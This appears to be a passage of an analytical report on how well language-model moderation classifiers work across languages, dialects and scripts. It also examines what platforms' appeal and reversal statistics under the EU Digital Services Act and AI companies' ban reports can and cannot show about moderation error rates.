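| NemoGuard, 8B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

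Llama Guard 4 scores almost a third lower in Arabic than in English, while Qwen3Guard scores almost as high in Arabic as in English. (In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as unsafe.) A model of this size therefore need not perform poorly in Arabic.

But the test differs considerably from moderating people. The models judge a chatbot's answers to prompts, and *PolyGuard* (2025) used two machine-translation models to build its data. Translated text tends to be grammatical and free of local slang, which probably makes it easier to judge than a real post. Bad translations could also lower scores for reasons unrelated to the guard model.

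Wang and Li's own model scores 0.94 in English and between 0.96 and 0.99 in every other language they list separately, about 20 points better than any competitor. They also released a Chinese collection that includes translated PolyGuard data, so readers would want to rule out overlap between the training and test data before believing the result.

The gaps between languages can reverse on another test. Wang and Li report that on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, WildGuard's score falls from 0.94 in English to 0.17 in Arabic, while Llama Guard 4's rises from 0.38 to 0.44.

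### How much harm the models miss

F1 doesn't show whether a low score comes from wrongful flags or missed violations. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reports recall on both tests, which shows what share of harmful prompts each model missed.

| Model | Missed on PolyGuard | Missed on RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard, 8B | 11% | 14% |
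| Qwen3Guard, 8B (strict) | 13% | 17% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B (loose) | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 42% | 71% |

On RTP-LX, 97% of the prompts that GPT-5.1 flagged were toxic, but it missed more than half of the toxic prompts. A platform that looked only at precision would think the model was working well. These figures pool English with the other languages, so they can't show which languages had the most misses.

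Bai and colleagues' results also conflict with Wang and Li's. For Qwen3Guard in loose mode, which counts "controversial" as safe, Wang and Li report an average F1 of 0.85 on RTP-LX, while Bai and colleagues report 0.52. Different ways of averaging over languages wouldn't produce a gap that large, so the two teams must have prompted the model or scored its answers differently. Language scores from different papers are not safe to compare, even when the model and the test have the same names.

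### Hate speech written by native speakers

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used HateCheck and its multilingual version instead of translated text. Native speakers wrote or checked the short test sentences in eleven languages. One group contains hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults, and the other contains harmless sentences that look like hate, for example because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A model that judges by vocabulary will get both groups wrong.

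The table gives the share of harmless sentences that each model flagged and the share of hateful ones that it missed.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged / missed | PolyGuard: flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| German | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Mandarin | 23% / 24% | 61% / 6% |
| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

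Both error rates depend on a model's threshold. To remove that effect, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often a model scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In English, Qwen3Guard reached 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87. Both scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. The sentences were not too hard to judge, since individual native speakers' accuracy, averaged across the hateful and harmless groups, reached 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

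Qwen3Guard scored almost as well in Arabic as in English on PolyGuard's translated replies, but it did worse on Arabic sentences written by native speakers. The difference may come from the translation or from the task, since implicit hate is harder to spot than a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb.

Romanised Hindi also shows why wrongful flags and missed violations need to be reported together. Both models can barely tell hateful and harmless Hindi apart, but they flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. Judged by wrongful flags alone, they would seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

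Even a model that is equally accurate in every language would show some gap between languages when tested. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten languages, 100 test cases in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the best and worst languages would differ by about 9 points by chance. The share of hate that Qwen3Guard misses differs by 69 points between its best and worst languages. Chance would produce a gap of about 24 points on this test, so it doesn't explain the whole difference.

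The exact figures warrant caution. The test sentences follow templates, and Sabadin and colleagues used both models outside their intended task, which is screening requests to chatbots. They gave neither model a platform's hate-speech policy, which might have reduced the wrongful flags. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of system the paper favours, although they tested none of its products.

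### The same post in Urdu and in English

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) describe the experiment closest to the 1,000-post example. They asked five general models to label about 4,500 Urdu posts as hate, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English, with an instruction not to soften them, and labelled its own translations. The labelling instructions were always in English.

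| Model | Label changed | Harmful in English, normal in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues concentrate on the last column, the harm that a model misses in Urdu. But these misses account for less than a third of the changes for every model. The rest are changes between "hate" and "offensive" or posts that the model flagged in Urdu and passed in English. People whose posts were flagged only in Urdu have the most reason to appeal. The researchers give no separate rate for this group, though they report that the two small models moved many posts from a harmful label in Urdu to "normal" in English.

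The change in language may not explain all of this. Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test on 125 posts with translations from Google Translate and from NLLB, an open translation model. Labels differed from those for the Urdu originals on 12% to 15% of posts with Google's translations and on 19% to 25% with NLLB's. Labels also differed between the two English translations of the same post in 14% to 23% of cases.

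The models therefore judged two English versions of a post differently about as often as they did the Urdu original and its translation. NLLB's translations are probably worse than Google's, which would exaggerate the disagreement. Still, these numbers are not enough to support Kara-Isitt and colleagues' explanation that the script itself changes how the models behave. Some of the changes probably come from ordinary sensitivity to rewording, and some may be jitter, which neither measure subtracts.

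Translation doesn't always have so large an effect. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how image generators' safety filters treat dialect, compared prompts with versions translated into another language and back. A moderation filter gave both versions the same verdict 98.9% of the time. Such high agreement is more likely with two possible verdicts than with three, and more likely still if most of the prompts are harmless.

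### Training data

The most obvious cause of these gaps is that models are trained on far more English than any other language. In a 2023 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, Nicholas and Bhatia examined how companies use multilingual language models to analyse and moderate content. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, they found that the models work substantially better in English and that many languages of the Global South have little training data.

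That report predates all the models in this section, and part of its finding is out of date. Spanish, German and Italian now come close to English on several tests. The lowest-scoring languages have improved less, and a better model can widen the gap between languages. When Sabadin and colleagues replaced the smallest version of Qwen3Guard with one more than ten times its size, the average score for separating hateful from harmless sentences rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

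Adding a language to the training set is not enough either. PolyGuard was trained on Arabic and Hindi, but it separated the sentences in those languages no better than Qwen3Guard did.

None of the eleven languages is usually considered low-resource, so the results probably understate the problem for languages such as Tigrinya or Quechua. Sabadin and colleagues collect the scarcer evidence on such languages. On AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in fifteen African languages labelled by native speakers, performance depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also describes opposite failures by platforms in the Global South, with some not moderating at all and others removing posts because of keywords taken out of context. In a test of Southeast Asian languages, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog.

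Failures to moderate content in some languages have had serious consequences. A 2018 assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's systems had failed to detect content against the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases involve systems older than policy-as-prompt, so they show the harm at stake but are less useful for predicting how today's models would perform.

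Researchers have also paid little attention to some very widely spoken languages. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine years of a leading workshop on online abuse. Five or six were about German, but none was about Urdu, which has 246 million speakers, or Bengali, which has more.

### Translation

A platform can try to compensate for the lack of data by translating every post into English first. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system in which one component identifies the language, a second translates the text, and a third evaluates the English version.

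Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite earlier research in which models classified text in three low-resource South Asian languages better after it was translated into English. But for posts that mix languages, translation made detection noticeably worse.

When a text is translated before the model judges it, the model may judge the author on words they didn't write. A translator can drop the irony from a joke or turn a mild insult into a strong one. The Urdu experiment shows that the choice of translation software alone can change the label.

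Translation also causes problems in training. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a moderation model for the Singapore government and tried training it on local comments that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Malay and Tamil. The translations lowered the model's scores, so the team removed them. After reading the translations, they suspect that these either lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. Bai and colleagues, who also trained on translated text, rechecked each translation against the policy and discarded those whose meaning had shifted.

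### Dialect and mixed languages

Models also make errors across dialects of English. In a 2019 study that Sabadin and colleagues review, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that part of the bias came from the human labels. If the reference labels used to test a model contain the same bias, a model that penalises a dialect will score well for doing so.

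In Singapore, people often write Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and local slang. Tan and colleagues tested commercial filters and guard models on RabakBench, a local benchmark. These are the F1 scores for Singlish and Tamil:

| System | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.63 | 0.73 |
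| Llama Guard 4 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

OpenAI's filter did better in Singlish than in Tamil, where it hardly worked. Google's filter and Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil, even though much of Singlish is English. The quality of moderation therefore depends on the product as well as the user's language.

LionGuard 2 benefits from training data from the same setting. Tan and colleagues found that a version trained only on Singaporean comments averaged an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for a version trained only on public English datasets.

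Script also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models did worst on Hindi in Latin letters. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that labels changed least often for posts in romanised Urdu and posts mixing it with English. One might expect similar results, since spoken Hindi and Urdu are closely related.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different models and measurements. A model could misread a romanised post, misread its English translation in the same way, and get a perfect consistency score. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call their pattern suggestive because it rests on one dataset for each kind of writing.

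### Local meaning

People who share a language can still disagree about what a sentence means or whether it is acceptable. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, give the example of 媳婦 (xífù), which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere. They also note that the expected label for a prompt about same-sex marriage may differ between Taiwan and Singapore, although people speak Mandarin in both.

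Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, tested guard models on 665 prompts based on Taiwanese chatbot conversations and forum posts. Of these, 133 were unsafe. At least two people labelled the prompts that needed a human decision.

Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the unsafe prompts, or 44%, and wrongly flagged only 14 of the safe ones. About 69% of the misses used a format from Taiwanese forums in which people phrase an insult or a provocation as a casual question. One was a question about how many more years it would take for gay people to die out, now that they could marry. Other missed prompts used Taiwanese Hokkien words spelled with Chinese characters chosen for their sound, so reading them as Mandarin gives the wrong meaning.

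Qwen3Guard in strict mode made the opposite mistake, flagging 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Chu and colleagues regard this as normal civic discussion in Taiwan, although it would be sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the only one of these models that depends on a policy in the prompt, received Llama Guard's policy. It wrongly flagged 7% of the safe prompts, more than any other model. Even a model built to follow any policy needs one that fits the place where people will use it.

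After Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 local examples, it caught 94% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, and the same team labeled both, which gave the model an advantage. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the original model lacked local knowledge more than general ability.

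In local training, it is hard to decide whose judgment counts as local. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2026) found that most filters overlook culture, so they built an Arabic and English filter that scores cultural awareness as well as safety. They used a panel of language models to produce the training scores.

### Policies written in English

With policy-as-prompt, the model must apply a policy written in one language to posts in another, a cause of inconsistency that older classifiers didn't have. The Urdu experiment can't measure this effect because its instructions stayed in English while the language of the posts changed.

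To separate the effect of the policy's language from that of the post's language, a researcher needs to test the policy and the post in two languages each, in all four combinations. If verdicts on a Swahili post change when the policy changes from English to Swahili, the policy's language matters. If verdicts change only with the language of the post, translating the policy won't remove the difference.

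*UbuntuGuard* (2026) provides material for this kind of test in African languages. GPT-5 wrote safety policies in English for a set of queries, and software turned the policies and queries into conversations. The researchers then translated both the policies and the conversations into several languages, so a test can change the language of one without changing the other. But a Kenyan community writing its own rule might define harm differently, and translating an English rule wouldn't reveal that.

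Translating a policy also rewords it. Weng and colleagues found that equivalent rewrites within English changed up to about 10% of a model's verdicts beyond jitter, and a translation can much more easily alter the strength of an obligation or the place of an exception. A fair comparison across languages would need bilingual annotators to confirm that both versions mean the same thing, as the study's annotators did for the English rewrites.

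Mozilla AI's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* held the policies constant and compared scores for English and Farsi answers from a chatbot in a humanitarian setting. It found gaps between the scores and problems with the models' reasoning. In a follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Mozilla AI announced further tests in English and Farsi and in English and Spanish.

Models don't always answer in the language of the prompt, either. *Mod-Guide* (2026), a study of moderation for religious and ethnic minorities, found that models prompted in Bengali tended to reply mainly in English, so the researchers had to add an instruction to translate the answer. A platform that skips this step could explain a removal to people in a language they can't read.

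### Languages spoken by 98% of people online

Meta plans to extend its AI enforcement from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online, but broad coverage is little evidence of accuracy. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, yet in Sabadin and colleagues' test it missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic.

Meta did not break down the test results in its announcement by language. The independent tests above can't replace that breakdown, because none examined the enforcement systems in the announcement, though some examined models that Meta has released to the public, such as Llama Guard. They also cover far fewer languages. RTP-LX has 28, PolyGuard 17 and Multilingual HateCheck ten besides English, and many of these languages are the same.

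Counting people by the language they speak also hides the groups with the worst results. A Hindi speaker counts as covered even if they write in Latin letters, and a Singaporean counts as an English speaker even if they write in Singlish.

Meta could test its claim without revealing how its models work. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that where the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose rate is 10 points higher. Wrongful flags and missed violations need separate cases, so testing a single rule in 80 languages would take roughly 32,000 cases, all labelled by people who speak the relevant language. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many.

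## What appeal and reversal records show about error

Benchmarks and rewording experiments need researchers to collect cases and pay people to judge them. Appeals produce second opinions on real decisions as a by-product, and platforms and AI companies publish many of the appeal and reversal counts. People most often quote the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses, which can easily be mistaken for an error rate.

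### From 0.4% to 99.4%

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 1,000 of the authors appeal, and the platform reverses 400 of the removals. The overturn rate is 40%.

If the reviewers decided all 1,000 appeals correctly, 400 of those removals were wrong and 600 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,000 removals, so the records are consistent with any error rate from 0.4% (400 / 100,000), if all of those were right, to 99.4% (99,400 / 100,000), if all of them were wrong.

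The error rate would be 40% only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone whose post the platform removed, and there is little reason to expect that. People who feel wronged are probably more likely to appeal, but some people whose posts were wrongly removed never notice or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. If the 400 removals the platform reversed were its only mistakes, the overturn rate could range from 0.4%, if everyone whose post was removed appealed, to 100%, if only those 400 people did.

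### Reversals as a lower bound

The low end of that range is still useful. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, build a test on it in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). It uses these quantities:

- D is the number of removals in a defined group.
- R is the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal.
- F is the number that were wrong under the platform's own policy, which nobody knows.

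Each reversal is a removal that the platform has admitted was wrong, so R can't be larger than F. This is true no matter who appeals, although R is small and the bound is weak if only a few confident people do. It is also true before all the appeals have arrived, because a partial count of reversals can't be larger than the final one.

Some reversals will themselves be mistakes. If ε is the share of reversals that were not genuine admissions of error, then:

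F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

Now suppose the platform has announced an error budget, b, which is the largest share of removals that it will accept being wrong. A precision target of 97% gives a budget of 3%. The platform has missed its target if:

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a platform makes one million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%, against a budget of 3%, or 30,000 wrongful removals. The platform could still have stayed within budget if at least 17,000 of the reversals were mistakes. The break-even value of ε is therefore 1 − 30,000 / 47,000, or 36.2%. The breach would show up after about 64% of the 47,000 reversals had arrived, or after 20% if the total were going to reach 150,000.

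The 36.2% margin is narrower than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. They treat it as wide because the platform would have to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted, but reviewers could be wrong that often without being especially careless. Suppose 200,000 people appeal, including all 30,000 whose posts the platform wrongly removed. If the reviewers grant those 30,000 appeals and correctly reject 90% of the other 170,000, they reverse 47,000 removals, and 17,000 of those reversals, or 36.2%, are mistakes. Some mistaken reversals could also come from jitter if the platform reviews appeals by running the same model again.

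The same reasoning gives an upper limit on recall. Suppose a platform's systems remove a million posts, and the platform then removes another 140,000 violating posts that its systems missed but users reported. Even if all million removals were correct, recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This limit holds only if the million includes all correct removals by all the platform's systems.

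### What breaks the bound

The bound holds only if the reversals come from the same group of removals that D counts. Agarwal and colleagues define a group narrowly, by policy area, market, language, part of the service, model version, type of enforcement and period. If a platform counts the reversals it made between July and December, some will concern posts it removed in June, and the bound no longer holds. Each removal can count only once, but one bad decision may produce many wrongful removals, as happened with a Colombian cartoon whose removals drew 215 appeals.

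The second reviewer must also have the same evidence and policy as the first, and apply the same standard. If Dana's friend wins by explaining that the two of them have baked together for years, the reversal doesn't count toward the bound, because the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence the model had. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt also fails this condition, because it applies a different standard on appeal. So the bound leaves out some of the appeals that help people most.

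Finally, the platform has to set the target in advance, for the group in question, and as a commitment. If the target was only an aspiration, exceeding it proves only that the platform fell short of what it hoped to achieve.

When the test finds a breach, Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is mismatched records. For example, a table of restored posts may combine successful appeals with bulk restorations after a faulty classifier. Finding such a mismatch would still be useful, because a platform that can't match its reversals to its removals doesn't know which removals its precision figure covers.

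### Why a pass proves nothing

In the first example, the bound is 0.4%, which is within a 3% budget even though up to 99.4% of the removals could be wrong. A platform can also stay within the budget by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

If people can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, so a platform with a 3% budget will pass however badly it enforces its rules. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative". A platform is also likely to pass if a stable model decides appeals against its own verdicts, because R will then stay near zero.

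An audit, in which reviewers judge a random sample of removals, can estimate the errors that nobody appealed. But comparing the audit with the reversals doesn't produce a better alarm, because it tests the measurements rather than the enforcement. Suppose an audit of a million removals puts precision between 94% and 96%, so that at most 60,000 were wrong. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so more than 60,000 reversals would mean that the audit's range missed the true value or that one of the other conditions failed. A 95% interval misses in that direction about 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the enforcement is. If wrongful removals doubled, an accurate audit would find lower precision, which would raise the alarm's threshold. Testing the enforcement still requires a separate target.

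The paper is theoretical. Agarwal and colleagues did not try the method on any platform's records, including Meta's.

### Reversals in the EU reports

The richest public source of appeal and reversal records is the reports that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) relays the European Commission's totals for the law's first two years. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

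Reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A seller may win by correcting a listing or sending in a missing document, so some of the decisions SHEIN reversed may have been right at the time. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

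*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its terms of service and the precision it claimed for its automated moderation. Combining the two sources gives a rough version of the reversal bound.

| Platform | Actions | Reversals | Reversals / actions | Errors implied by claimed precision |
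|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 7.1 million | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 2.0 million | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 0.7 million | 0.9% | 13.7% (users' posts), 3.7% (ads) |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 3.5 million | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.02 million | 0.1% | 6.0% |

Instagram and TikTok each reversed more actions than their claimed precision implies were wrong. If 97% of Instagram's 55.9 million actions were correct, about 1.7 million were wrong, yet Instagram reversed about 3.5 million.

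The most likely explanation is again that the counts measure different things. Some complaints come from people who reported a post that the platform left up, and reversing those decisions doesn't mean a post was wrongly removed. Some concern actions from the previous half-year. The precision figures cover automated moderation, but people made some of the contested decisions. These two results are therefore weak evidence that Instagram or TikTok enforces its rules badly, but they mean that outsiders can't reconcile the published precision with the published reversals.

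The low figures for YouTube and Snapchat are no more reassuring, because they don't prove that the platforms' original decisions were correct. According to Maynard, YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months. These suspensions may discourage people from appealing.

Even the number of actions is uncertain. Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision, and Trujillo and colleagues found that these records often disagree with the platforms' own reports. TikTok reported 259 million actions but sent records for 169 million, and using the lower figure would raise its bound from 2.8% to 4.2%. YouTube reported 30 million actions on users' posts but sent records for only 170,000.

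### Language models inside "automated means"

None of these counts separates decisions by language models from other automated decisions. The EU's records have a field for whether a decision was fully, partly or not automated, but no category for language models.

Automation covers three kinds of technology in Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025): limits on how fast an account can act, software that matches copies of known violations, and artificial intelligence. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 14.3 million pieces of ordinary content in the EU, 12.3 million of them automatically. More than half of the automatic removals, 6.8 million, were for spam. About 59% of removals for bullying and harassment were automatic, but the report doesn't break those down by technology.

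Platforms don't agree on what counts as an automated decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports for the second half of 2025 but marked no individual record as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made the decisions on the same day that users posted the content.

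Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The article gives no appeal outcomes, and the 94.1% figure again covers every kind of automation.

### What "accuracy" leaves undefined

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. The common template calls for accuracy, precision and recall, and a description of how the platform calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the template specifies which cases the platform should measure or who should judge whether a decision was correct.

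A platform could measure the accuracy of its removals by having reviewers re-examine a random sample, or by counting every decision as accurate unless an appeal overturned it. In the example with 100,000 removals and 400 reversals, the second method would give an accuracy of 99.6%. Reversals can't be used to check that number, because the platform calculated it from them, and the accuracy figure would rise if the platform rejected more appeals. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025), which Agarwal and colleagues also cite, found that platforms used labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that aren't equivalent.

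Platforms appear to have measured very different sets of cases, based on their published numbers. For every 1,000 correct flags, TikTok's precision of 0.976 implies about 25 wrong flags, and its recall of 0.938 implies about 66 missed violations. At an accuracy of 91.8%, these 91 errors are 8.2% of all cases, which implies a total of about 1,106 cases, including 1,066 violations. The last column below shows the same calculation for other platforms.

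| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most 1% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 0.86 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

Facebook seems to have counted many harmless posts that its systems left alone when it calculated accuracy, while TikTok counted almost none. Facebook's systems could therefore have an accuracy of 100% and still miss nearly half of all violations. YouTube's systems caught 0.15% of violations by its own figures, and their accuracy of 98.9% was the same as that of a program that never flagged anything.

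Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from the same set of cases. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least 89% even if its systems had correctly passed no harmless posts. Perhaps Snapchat averaged the figures across countries or took them from different samples.

The law also requires a breakdown by official EU language, which would help fill the gap in evidence about languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so a figure for Belgium, for example, would combine posts in Dutch, French and German. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

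No platform has to announce an error budget, which is a larger gap for anyone who wants to use the reversal bound. The law requires a platform to report its past accuracy, but a figure calculated afterwards isn't a promise that the platform can break. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target fixed in advance for each group of decisions, alongside the number of removals, how many were open to appeal, and how many the platform reversed. They concede that platforms might set very easy targets. To discourage this, they suggest requiring each platform to publish the same target it uses internally.

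### Meta's worldwide figures

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, but this figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram were wrong by Meta's own standard.

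Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit in which people label a sample of the content that Meta acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. The resulting precision figure covers most enforcement actions. Because the figure doesn't depend on appeals, reversals could in principle be used to test it.

Meta has published no target for reversals, and it doesn't report them separately from other restored content. On its report's hateful conduct page, Meta explains that "restored content" includes successful appeals, mistakes it found itself, and posts it restored because circumstances had changed. According to Meta, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. If Meta restored those posts in bulk, the total would rise even if no appeals succeeded.

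The worldwide error rates of 8% to 9% are also more than twice the 3% to 4% that Meta's EU reports imply for the second half of 2025. Both may be right, because the EU figures cover automated moderation in one region and an earlier period, but someone quoting Meta's precision could choose either set of figures.

Meta says it used language models on Facebook "to close enforcement gaps" on nudity, and that this reduced the share of views going to such content from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. It gives no error rate for the models' own decisions. The models may make fewer mistakes than the systems they replaced, as Meta's internal tests suggest, or they may remove both more violations and more innocent posts. Overall precision doesn't show which is true.

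### Out-of-court bodies

In the EU, people can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), one of the largest sources of data, covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that period the centre made 10,285 decisions on disputes with platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. When it reviewed the content, it upheld 1,193 of the platforms' decisions and overturned 1,714. In the other 7,378 disputes, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

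The overturn rate is 59% without the default decisions and 88% with them. The centre made the default decisions without seeing the content, so the platforms' error rate in those disputes is unknown, as it is for the unappealed posts. Had the centre seen the content in every dispute, it might have disagreed with the platforms in anywhere from 17% to 88% of them.

Maynard counts 7,770 out-of-court decisions across the EU in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platforms. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. Default decisions could explain much of the figure even if neither suggestion is right. For the first half of 2025, Agarwal and colleagues cite a Commission figure of 52% for more than 1,800 disputes.

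The centre's results also depend on what the platform did:

| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of the reviewed disputes were about posts that platforms had left up, so the overall 59% overstates how often someone with a removed post wins. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 17 of 40 removals for harassment and bullying, the category Dana's friend would fall into. The evidence is weakest for account suspensions. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned them, but the centre rarely received the last post that had supposedly broken the rules.

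About 300 reversals set only a negligible lower bound on wrongful removals, given hundreds of millions of actions. They are more informative about the platforms' own appeals. An outside reviewer overturning a removal that the platform had stood by suggests that the platform's count of reversals leaves out some mistakes. The number left out is unknown because only the most determined users get this far. The centre doesn't break its results down by whether a person, a language model or other software made the original decision.

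### Account bans by AI companies

AI companies enforce written policies on their own users too, and a banned user can lose access to a tool they need for work. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives counts for the first half of 2026. The earlier rows come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its report for the second half of 2025.

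| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Overturned / banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. A higher rate of mistaken bans would explain why reversals rose faster than bans, but so would a more generous review of appeals. If reviewers decided all 398,000 appeals correctly, about 356,000 of the appealed bans were right and 42,000 were wrong. Because most bans were never appealed, the error rate across all bans could still be anywhere from 0.4% to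 97%. Some appeals may also be counted in a later period than the ban, since someone banned in December may not appeal until January.

Not all of these bans were judgments about what a person wrote. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The description of the figures for the first half of 2025 mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but the two later reports also mention the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't divide the bans by reason or say how many a language model decided.

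OpenAI's main page, *Trust & transparency*, doesn't allow even this calculation. It gives counts of government requests for data and of child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but none of bans, appeals or reinstatements. OpenAI files its EU complaint figures in separate spreadsheets, which count warnings as suspensions of service, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Dividing reversals by "suspensions" would therefore mix people who lost access with people who were only warned. The letter describes OpenAI's moderation as a combination of automated tools and people, but doesn't separate out language models.

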